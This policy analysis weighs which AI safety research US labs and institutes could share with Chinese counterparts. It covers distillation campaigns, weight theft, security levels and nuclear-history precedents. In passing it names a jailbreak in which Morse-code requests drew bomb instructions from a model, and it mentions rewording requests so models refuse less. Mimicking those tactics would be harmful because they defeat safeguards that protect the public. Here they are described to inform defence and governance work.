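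Joint work can easily strengthen another country's industry while advancing AI research in general. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in China in 1998, and Bucknall and colleagues describe it as the most prominent example in AI software of an American venture that strengthened Chinese industry. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced AI research in general. This was not safety research, but people who learn to run large experiments on a safety project can use the same skills elsewhere.

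Bucknall and colleagues rate each area on these two risks, and on exposed secrets and openings for harm:

| Area | Advances models everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
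| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification research is less likely to pass on dangerous capability because it usually confirms a claim about a model without improving the model. For example, a method for proving how much computing power a training run used doesn't teach anyone to train a better model. The partners can also agree beforehand on what to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed surveillance flights over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still notice how its security works, or a partner might hide a flaw in the shared tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

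Protocols carry even less risk of passing on dangerous capability, because they mostly record what both sides already know and nobody has to give a rival access to a model. States and companies sometimes push for standards that favour their own industries, but Bucknall and colleagues consider Chinese misuse of standard-setting the exception.

Infrastructure carries more risk because it has many uses. A partner could use computers meant for safety experiments to train a hostile model. The other partners might notice, though, since they would be using the same machines. Software for running tests is much less of a concern.

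The ratings are reasoned judgements. Bucknall and colleagues give a short argument for each one, but did not measure how much any joint project had improved a rival's models. No area rates above moderate on any risk, and many ratings differ by only half a step, so another careful group could easily rank the areas differently.

The ratings also depend on whether the researchers had more or less sensitive work in mind for each area. Protocols get the lowest rating for the risk of exposing secrets, partly because rivals could avoid subjects that touch on national security. Rivals could also limit joint evaluations to bias and false answers, as Bucknall and colleagues recommend, but the rating for evaluations reflects tests on weapons and cyberattacks. If the researchers had compared work of similar sensitivity, the gap between protocols and evaluations would probably be smaller.

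Work that is low-risk to share may also bring little benefit. For example, a protocol that records what both sides know can prevent misunderstandings, but a Chinese lab won't learn much from it about making a model safe.

### Why tests for dangerous capabilities are the hard case

A good test for a dangerous ability must specify what the dangerous act involves. To test whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen, experts have to decide which steps are difficult, write questions about them and supply the right answers. Anyone who received the test and wanted to build a biological weapon would learn which problems to solve first. A lab could also train a model to do well on the test, as RAND warned about tests of cyberattack ability. Bucknall and colleagues think such tests would do little to advance the best models compared with companies' direct efforts to improve them. However, they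 worry that sharing the tests would pass on specialist knowledge.

Elicitation, the process of drawing out a model's best performance, also involves sensitive methods. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government institutes, says that evaluators testing the upper limit of a model's ability may need to adjust their requests from run to run so that the model refuses less often. An attacker would do much the same. Broad advice like this reveals little, but a record of the requests that worked would save the attacker most of the effort.

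Sometimes even a short warning gives away the method. Song and colleagues describe a model that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, a weakness that people discovered only after its release. A lab that told others about this would help them check their own models, but it would also show anyone who saw the warning exactly what to try. The safest course is probably to repair the model, warn other developers privately and publish the details later, but this doesn't work for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

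Song and colleagues suggest that a company or country may benefit from telling others when a new system creates a global risk of criminal misuse, because they can then help reduce it. They add that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share. Researchers from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Chinese Academy of Sciences contributed to the document, as did people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All took part as individuals, so none of their employers has promised to follow it. Still, the document suggests that Chinese and American specialists can agree in principle on what makes sharing difficult.

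Sharing test results can be risky even when they contain no instructions. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that a developer who sees a competitor's results may realise it is falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. Results from an unreleased model could also lead a competitor to rush out its own product. As one remedy, the paper suggests reporting only that a model has passed a high threshold. An American lab might tell a Chinese institute that its new model can break into a defended company network, but leave out the exact score and the steps.

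The institute would then have little besides the lab's word as a reason to believe the report. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) discusses how full transcripts of a company's tests help outside evaluators find mistakes and misleading results, but may reveal hazardous information. It suggests that companies remove sensitive passages that aren't central to the findings and restrict who sees high-risk reports. This is harder between rivals, because a partner who distrusts the sender will want more detail, while the sender will want to give less. Verification methods might eventually let a partner check a result without seeing everything behind it.

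Some of these tests are public, however, including the browser test used on Kimi K3, so an American lab would achieve nothing by refusing to send that one to Moonshot AI.

### What safety institutes tell their allies

Government safety institutes have to decide how much to tell even friendly countries. NAAIMES, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CAISI, the American member and part of the standards agency NIST, participates partly to "counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

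In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, Thurnherr (2025) proposed rules for what the British and American institutes should share with this network. Sharing can help the institutes agree on standards, trust each other and avoid duplicating work. But each new recipient makes a leak more likely, and the institutes often depend on companies to give them access voluntarily. If the British institute passed on OpenAI's private test results, OpenAI might stop providing them.

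Thurnherr asks whether the information is proprietary, and whether a leak could advance capabilities or endanger national security. The answers place it in one of three tiers:

- **"No Brainers"**, which the institutes should share by default: lessons about running an institute, research agendas, standards for evaluations and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, and software for running tests.
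- **"Gray Area"**, which they should decide case by case: early results of safety research, forecasts of risks and capabilities, detailed evaluation methods, and test results for models already on the market.
- **"High Trust"**, which they should not share with the whole network by default: test results for unreleased models, access to those models, detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, and proprietary information such as weights, private datasets and secret algorithms.

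A model's test results move from the most restricted tier to the middle one when the company releases the model, because they no longer reveal an unannounced product. The level of detail also matters, because a full report of a break-in at a lab could show thieves how to repeat it. Thurnherr thinks the institutes might share a less detailed version.

Early safety research is in the middle tier because it may contain ideas for improving models. Thurnherr argues that making AI safer also makes it more reliable, so nobody can cleanly separate the two kinds of work. Bucknall and colleagues agree, but Thurnherr was one of those colleagues, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

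Thurnherr wrote about a network made up mostly of American allies, but part of the reasoning applies to China. Items belong in the first tier only if a leak, including one to China, would do little harm. If the tiers are right, an American institute could share its definition of an AI incident with a Chinese one at little risk. The middle tier is much harder to justify for China, because sharing with a Chinese institute would give the information directly to a rival government, while sharing with an ally only risks a leak to it.

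Thurnherr calls the proposal tentative and its categories too broad. For example, results on a biology test may be far more sensitive than results on a bias test. Sharing also carries a risk unrelated to China. If every institute adopts the same methods, they may all miss the same danger.

The network's public work has mostly stayed in the less sensitive areas. Members jointly tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. In July 2026 the network openly published a best-practice guide, which any Chinese lab can read. The guide covers general methods of elicitation but leaves out both studies of how much a model helps a human user with a task and attempts to break a model's safeguards.

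Canada's safety institute has proposed a similar limit on what evaluators publish. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the proposal as maximum transparency with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would explain a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive material, such as questions about weapons or cyberattacks, or methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. This is partly to prevent misuse. A model trained on the test questions can also score well without having the ability being tested, so evaluators have reason to withhold some questions even from close allies.

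### A worked example

The tiers and ratings sort information by risk, but a decision also has to count the benefit. The rule and numbers below are this report's own illustration, not estimates from any study. Suppose an American institute has a training method that makes AI agents less likely to escape from their test environments, and is deciding whether to give it to a Chinese lab. It should share the method when

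t(1 − g)aH > (1 − f)bv

The left side is the harm that sharing would be expected to prevent, and the right side is the cost of the capability it would pass on. The letters stand for:

- *t*: the chance that the lab uses the method
- *a*: how much the method cuts the probability of a serious accident
- *H*: the harm such an accident would do
- *g*: the share of the safety gain that would have come anyway
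- *b*: the months of progress in capability that the method provides
- *v*: the cost to the sender of each month the recipient gains
- *f*: the share of the capability gain that would have come anyway

Harm and cost must be measured in the same units. Suppose the accident would do 1,000 units of harm, and the method would cut its probability by 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance the lab uses the method, and that half of the safety gain would have come anyway. The left side is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.004 × 1,000 = 1.

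On the other side, suppose the method gives the lab one month of progress, which sets the United States back by 4 units. If the lab would have made 90% of that progress by itself (*f* = 0.9), the right side is 0.1 × 1 × 4 = 0.4, and the institute should share the method. If the lab would have made only half of it, the right side rises to 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2, and the institute should not share. The answer changes when *f* falls below 0.75, even if the method and the lab stay the same.

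In the second case, even if the lab were certain to use the method, the left side would only rise to 2, which is a tie. In this example, what the lab would have achieved without help matters more than whether it can be trusted to use the method. Evidence about how fast Chinese labs progress without American help is therefore as relevant as evidence about their character.

A simple ratio of safety to capability also isn't enough because it leaves out these two shares. If a method is already public, *f* and *g* are both close to 1, and sending a copy makes hardly any difference. The best candidates for sharing are methods whose capability gain would have come anyway but whose safety gain would not. There may be quite a few of these, because companies have strong commercial reasons to look for ways to make their models more useful and weaker reasons to make them safer. A detailed test for biological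 weapons is probably a worse candidate, since many labs lack the specialists to write one.

The numbers are much harder to find in practice. Nobody can measure whether a method cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1.6% when no such catastrophe has happened. People also disagree about whose harm to count. An American official who counts only harm to Americans will get a smaller *H* than a researcher who counts harm to everyone.

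The formula also leaves out two of the four risks that Bucknall and colleagues identify: exposing secrets unrelated to AI and giving a partner an opening to do harm. These risks may be small when a method is sent as a document, but in a joint test on a shared computer system they could be larger than everything in the formula.

It also doesn't account for how people respond. RAND worried that an army might put a more controllable model into weapons sooner, which could cancel the safety gain or even make *a* negative. But the recipient might also send back something useful, such as a warning about its own agents. Thurnherr hopes that openness about less sensitive work will build trust for closer cooperation later, which could make a first exchange worthwhile even if it prevents few accidents by itself.

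Finally, the formula includes only the Chinese lab as a recipient. If the lab uses the method in an open-weight model, anyone who downloads it gets some of the benefit, including the extra capability. More users would have a safer model, but criminals could train the safety out and keep the added capability.

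## How knowledge leaves a closed lab

An American lab achieves little by refusing to share a training method with a Chinese lab if the method reaches China anyway. Knowledge can leave a closed lab by at least four routes: outsiders can train on its models' answers, steal its files, hire its staff or read its papers. What they gain depends on the route. A competitor can use stolen weights to run the lab's current model immediately, whereas hiring an engineer may teach it how to build the next one.

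### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing software. It writes thousands of repair tasks, sends them to a stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It can test the repaired programs and discard any that still fail. It then trains its own model (the student) on the rest, adjusting the weights to make the student more likely to produce each next word of the teacher's answers. If this works, the student also improves at repairs that weren't among the original tasks.

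Developers routinely distil their own models. Helen Toner points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. Toner leads a Georgetown University centre on technology and security, and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

Outside distillers get less information from the teacher than its owner does. Before each word, a model calculates a probability for every possible next word. After "take the tablets with", it might give "food" 60%, "water" 35% and "milk" 5%. The owner can train a student on all of these probabilities, but outsiders have only the text, according to *DistillGuard* (2026). Outsiders probably need more examples to teach a student as much.

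A lab can also use another lab's model to score its own model's answers during training. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that DeepSeek effectively used Claude as a reward model in this way. A model trained like this doesn't have to copy Claude's answers, and it might even learn to write better ones, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one.

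### Why some abilities are easier to copy

In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from the American company Meta, on answers from three American models. They tested the copies on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and MATH, a set of much harder competition problems. For comparison, they trained another copy on only questions and final answers.

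| Training | Correct on GSM8K | Correct on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Worked answers from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Worked answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Worked answers from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Seeing the teacher's working raised the score by about 50 percentage points on the school problems, but by about five at most on the competition problems. A likely reason is that a small model can imitate a few steps of arithmetic more easily than the choice of a good approach to an unfamiliar problem. Some of the large gain may also come from learning to write out the working at all, rather than from learning mathematics.

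The leading Chinese models are hundreds of times larger than this student. They could learn harder things from the same answers, but they also start from a much higher level, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much they would gain.

Distillers also do better when they concentrate on one valuable skill. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes this as the more relevant threat to companies that sell access to a model, because a distiller can use all its requests on a single skill such as writing code. Copying a model's general ability is harder. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that imitations of ChatGPT picked up its style but fell short on harder tasks. The paper's own student model, Lion, did better than earlier imitations after about 450,000 requests to ChatGPT, but still trailed it at complex reasoning.

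Companies can make copying harder by hiding a model's reasoning and showing customers only a summary or the final answer. *The Distillation Game* found that a student model still learned a fair amount from summaries, though less than from full reasoning. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) says that hidden reasoning makes the standard distillation methods unworkable for agents, and proposes ways to learn from the teacher model's visible actions instead. Hiding the reasoning therefore probably slows copying but may not stop it.

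A distiller doesn't get the teacher's weights, code or training data, and still needs chips and engineers to build its own model. That model may also lack the teacher's safeguards, because a company that wants coding skill has no reason to keep the teacher's refusals in its training data. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) describes this as capability becoming "more portable than control", although the paper is a theory and its proposed remedy is untested on frontier models.

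Distilling a model requires getting answers from it, so Anthropic's decision to let only selected partners use Mythos Preview gives that model real protection. The protection weakens when a company sells a related product. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* describes Claude Fable as a way to bring some of Mythos's abilities to the public, and Fable 5 is among the models that American agencies say a Chinese company copied.

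### The accusations against Chinese companies

In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of those exchanges, according to Just Security. That month, OpenAI also told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written software to get around its access restrictions and collect answers, and Google reported similar attempts against Gemini.

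The White House followed in April with a memo on "industrial-scale" campaigns. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that these campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory, which gives separate details for each of the six companies. The table's entry for Z.AI is based on Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*.

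| Company | American models it allegedly copied | What it allegedly wanted | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 12, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, writing, agents | R1, V3 |
| Moonshot AI | 18, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Software engineering, mathematics | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image creation | Qwen |
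| MiniMax | Several Claude and Gemini models | Step-by-step reasoning, software engineering | M2 |
| StepFun | Nine Claude and GPT models | Coding, agents | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning | None named |

The agencies say the companies reached the models through intermediaries and pools of shared accounts that disguised who was asking. They put the total at billions of tokens (words or parts of words) across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI.

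That inference is doubtful. Frontier developers train on several trillion words, according to Toner, so billions of distilled tokens are probably a very small part of the total. A small amount of well-chosen text can matter a lot late in training, but its volume doesn't show how much it matters. In April, Toner told senators that distillation clearly helps Chinese labs but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She considers their scientists and engineers innovative.

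The account of Kimi K3 also suggests that Fable 5's answers played at most a limited role. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and British and American testers were already examining Kimi K3 in July. If Moonshot AI used Fable 5's answers, it must have done so late in Kimi K3's development, when most of the training was probably over.

The advisory specifies which models the companies copied and why, but its company-by-company account doesn't include the requests or account records behind these claims. The agencies also say that DeepSeek copied 12 models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, so the agencies may just have given the wrong period. The list of models for Moonshot AI includes GPT-oss-20b, which is weak evidence of wrongdoing because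 OpenAI gives away that model's weights.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek never claimed that the figure covered everything. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) notes that DeepSeek's technical report excluded earlier research and experiments from the figure.

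The agencies' claim that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns is weaker still. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that it is an inference, not a documented finding. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says that Beijing tacitly encourages the alleged practice.

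### China's reply, and an American admission

China's commerce ministry called the accusations baseless the next day. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said American developers have disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

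The ministry is right that training one model on another's answers is ordinary, and the agencies agree. The agencies object that companies disguised themselves to use models whose owners had barred them. Training on the answers of a Chinese open-weight model is different if the model's licence allows it, as many do. The ministry has issued a general denial that covers the disguised accounts, but it hasn't explained them.

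Elon Musk's testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI strengthens the charge of a double standard. A lawyer asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk answered that AI companies generally do this, and when the lawyer took that as a yes, he said "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*. *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* reports that people in the industry had long assumed American labs distilled each other's models. American labs also face lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers who say the labs trained on their work illegally.

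### Good faith and weak fences

If the accusations are true, the companies opened thousands of accounts under false pretences, which shows that they will break terms of use when they gain by it and expect no penalty. An American lab should therefore doubt that such a company would keep a promise never to train on a sensitive test the lab shared with it.

The evidence isn't equally strong against all six. Anthropic and the agencies both accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, while the case against StepFun depends much more on the agencies' claims. The agencies may have relied on Anthropic's records, in which case the two sets of accusations are partly based on the same evidence. Musk's admission suggests the temptation comes from competition in the industry as much as from anything particular to China. A lab that would refuse to work with Moonshot AI for this reason alone should be equally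 wary of xAI.

Breaking a rival's terms of sale is also different from breaking an agreement about safety. A company may feel little obligation to a seller that excludes everyone in its country, but still keep an agreement it helped to write and benefits from. A Just Security article recommends that the United States impose escalating sanctions on DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, but exempt dialogues about AI safety and risk.

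The same accusations suggest that restrictions are unreliable. Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers did not stop the alleged copying, and when the company closed accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. Just Security concludes that private defences can't solve the problem by themselves.

The advisory recommends that companies share warning signs with each other and quietly give suspected copiers worse answers. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), an economic model of the problem, finds that a large enough penalty can deter distillation completely when companies can detect it reliably. But copiers mix their requests with ordinary traffic, and an American regulator can't easily fine a company in Hangzhou. Lawfare expects Chinese labs to work hard to overcome any countermeasures the United States adopts.

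Some defences would also hinder safety work. An outside institute that tests a model sends it thousands of systematic requests, which can look like distillation. If the company secretly switches the institute to a weaker model, the results will be wrong. The agencies say companies should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but a company first has to know who they are. A Chinese institute that wanted accurate results would probably have to identify itself and ask for permission.

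Restrictions can preserve a lead even if some knowledge leaks out. Chinese models remain months behind American ones despite the alleged copying. A company that relied mainly on copying would have to wait for each new American model. Bessent went further in September, telling an audience that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". This is too strong, since a company can combine copied skills with its own discoveries.

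### Theft of weights and code

Someone who steals the weights gets the whole trained model and can use it without the owner's monitoring. RAND (2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, but estimated that using a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief doesn't get the team that built the model or most of their reasons for building it that way, although the weights can reveal some of the methods they used.

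RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier companies and government specialists, and proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for protecting weights. Each level adds to the one below it:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Good industry practice throughout the company; weights on a limited number of monitored systems |
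| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for weights in use by customers; supervision of everyone with access |

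The hardware limit in SL4 works because the weights are a very large file. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the computer storing it can send out only 1 megabyte a second, copying it would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit would not protect a one-page description of how the lab trained the model.

In 2024, RAND wrote that no lab could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

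Labs don't publicly say which security level they have reached, as a speaker notes in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), last updated in June, is meant to bring frontier AI facilities up to SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staffing because labs have to plan these years ahead. It would therefore be unwise to assume that any leading American lab could now stop a determined operation by Chinese intelligence. A Chinese lab that keeps the weights of its best models private has the same problem with American intelligence.

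The thefts Toner describes involved other kinds of material. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026, hackers took 4 terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. A lab's secrets can therefore also leave through its suppliers. Someone who steals training data gets the results of a lot of expensive human work, but still has to train a model on it.

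### What people carry with them

In January 2026, an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, of systematically taking confidential files in 2022 and 2023. Toner says he was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the files concerned Google's AI chips. Chip designs are of limited use without an advanced factory to make the chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, owns nearly all such factories.

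An employee can take knowledge out of a lab without taking any files. The most useful secret in a training method may be only a sentence or two long, and Toner says researchers frequently carry such secrets in their heads when they change employers, sometimes across borders. The new employer also gets someone who can explain the method and adapt it to different computers, and who could save months of experiments by saying which alternatives failed.

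Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how labs could protect this kind of knowledge, which they call algorithmic insights. They drew on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts and identified 44 ways these insights could leak. The experts thought even amateurs could often obtain them by exploiting people and careless procedures. Employees may also accidentally give away a method in a conference talk or over drinks.

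A stolen method can be more valuable than a stolen model, because a competitor can use it to build several generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of RLHF, which trains models on people's preferences. Anyone who had obtained it before its inventors published it could have made all their own later models more useful. But a method is worth much less to a company without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Many methods also lose their value when others discover them independently, sometimes within weeks.

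Toner does not say how many researchers move between American and Chinese labs. A total would be hard to interpret anyway, because one person who knows a crucial training method could matter more than a hundred who know only published work.

Excluding Chinese researchers from American labs would be a crude response. Toner stresses how much foreign nationals contribute to American AI, and wants labs to vet and monitor the people with access to the most sensitive secrets. A general ban would also push skilled people towards Chinese employers, which would partly defeat its purpose.

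Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead emphasise compartmentalisation most, which means giving each employee only the information needed for their job. They think most frontier developers may already take the basic precautions and could start formal programmes against insider threats now. Stopping the most capable states might require isolated offices, government-style vetting, and limits on travel and communication. Such measures would slow research and could also harm safety, because a safety team that can't see how another team trains a model may miss a dangerous shortcut.

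### Publication

A lab that publishes a method gives it to every competitor, legally and for free. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, became public this way, as did reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Readers don't get the weights, the private data or the small practical tricks that a paper leaves out. They learn that the result is possible, though they may need weeks of experiments to reproduce it.

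A product can reveal an idea even if its maker publishes no paper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an idea that competitors easily noticed and reproduced. Other techniques can't be detected in the finished model, so a lab can keep them secret for longer if its staff don't disclose them.

Publishing safety information gives away much less. Toner wants companies to tell the public, the government or an auditor their test results, the goals they train their models to pursue, why they think a model is safe enough, and how far they use AI to do AI research. She finds little overlap between this information and the trade secrets a competitor would want, such as model designs and training recipes. Some test results, including those on weapons, should still go only to the government. But Chinese copying alone doesn't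 justify a company's refusal to publish anything about its safety work.

### Is withholding futile, or is security too weak?

One could conclude from this that there is little point in withholding anything. Even the wartime atomic bomb project lost secrets to spies, and AI labs are much more open. If Chinese labs will soon have an American method anyway, the United States gains only a short delay by withholding it and gives up the benefits of sharing it.

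This argument is fairly persuasive for short ideas and for skills that a public model shows to every customer. It is much less persuasive for weights and for detailed tests of dangerous abilities that a lab never puts into a product. Thieves may get some of these, but a deliberate transfer would certainly hand them over complete and with instructions. Leaks also take time, which defenders can use.

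Leakage strengthens the case for sharing some safety techniques. Copiers and thieves look for whatever makes their models more powerful, so a Chinese lab may get much of the capability anyway but not the safety techniques. In the earlier worked example, sharing was the better choice in this situation.

The other reading is that labs should improve their security before they share anything sensitive. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on security levels, calls for a national push towards SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He warns that AI models will increasingly help less skilled attackers too. Material that two labs share is only as safe as the weaker lab's defences make it, so an American lab has good reason to ask how a Chinese partner would store it. The Chinese partner could fairly ask the same, given OpenAI's security record.

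Security is worth the investment whether or not anyone shares with China, because the labs already hold material that thieves want. But making SL5 a condition for all cooperation would be a mistake. It would delay even an exchange of incident notices until 2028 or later, although a notice can leave out anything worth stealing. The condition makes sense for sharing weights and detailed tests of weapons-related abilities. In the meantime, Chinese labs can improve their security with public American guidance, including RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard.

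## What restrictions did in nuclear and biological research

Governments have tried since the 1940s to stop other countries from obtaining dangerous research, so there is some evidence about what restriction achieves. Most of it is about nuclear weapons, and a more recent case involves experiments on viruses. Nobody knows what would have happened without the restrictions, so any estimate of their effect is partly guesswork.

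### Britain after 1946

Britain started the world's first project to design an atomic bomb in 1941, then contributed expertise and materials to the American wartime project. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, ended the partnership. It put American nuclear technology under a civilian commission, and its secrecy rules denied the technology even to allies who had helped create it.

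Britain carried on alone and tested an atomic bomb in October 1952. A month later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which left Britain several years behind again. The British cabinet decided in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb, and Britain successfully tested one in November 1957. In July 1958 Britain and the United States signed an agreement to exchange nuclear materials, technology and information. Britain later tested 24 devices at the American site in Nevada.

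The Act therefore didn't prevent a British bomb. It probably delayed one, but it is hard to say by how much, because post-war Britain was short of money and its returning scientists already knew a great deal. The Act more clearly slowed production, because Britain had to build its own plants, and the country had only ten atomic bombs in 1955. The Americans restored full cooperation only after Britain had shown that it could build both atomic and hydrogen bombs without them, by which time they had much less left to protect.

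A defender of the Act could reply that secrets shared with allies can leak. Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging Soviet spy at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, arrived with the British team.

### What the spies saved

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, closely copied it. The historian David Holloway judges in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen material. A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that espionage had saved the Soviets at least 18 months.

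Spying saved the Soviet Union only a modest amount of time, partly because the country was short of uranium. However good their drawings were, engineers still had to find uranium, refine it and build reactors. Perfect secrecy at Los Alamos might have delayed the Soviet bomb by about two years but would not have prevented it. That delay could have mattered a good deal, since the Korean War began ten months after the first Soviet test.

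In 1946 the United States also proposed international control of nuclear technology, in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how writers on AI use nuclear history. Chinese critics of American AI policy now make a similar complaint.

Nikita Khrushchev had promised to help China build a nuclear bomb, but the Soviet Union stopped helping in the late 1950s, when the two countries fell out. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, argues that the split helped China, because its programme would probably not have done as well if it had kept relying on Soviet help.

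This is possible, but the dates alone don't establish it. Soviet advisers had already helped set up the institute that supported China's early weapons work, so Moscow had passed on a good deal before it withdrew its help. The case is stronger evidence that a late cut-off fails than that an early one would have failed.

### Locks for other countries' weapons

The permissive action links that the United States shared with the Soviet Union stop anyone without the right code from arming a warhead. The earliest were little more than combination locks. Some blocked the cavity through which the nuclear material had to move, and others blocked an electrical circuit or the control panel.

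An engineer could explain a device this simple without revealing much about the warhead. Bucknall and colleagues cite the simplicity as one reason sharing was possible. They say the United States shared basic designs in the early 1960s. Another account dates the American offer to 1971.

The United States helped France indirectly in the early 1970s because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limited what American scientists could share. French scientists described their designs, and the Americans told them when they were going wrong. This "negative guidance" let the Americans help while learning more than they disclosed, although each correction still revealed some information. An AI safety institute could similarly comment on a foreign lab's test for dangerous capabilities instead of sharing its own.

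China got no such help. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen and brought back a Chinese request for the locks. According to Hecker, the Department of Energy refused, saying the NPT did not allow it, and Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. When China asked for information in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it thought the answer would reveal too much about American warheads.

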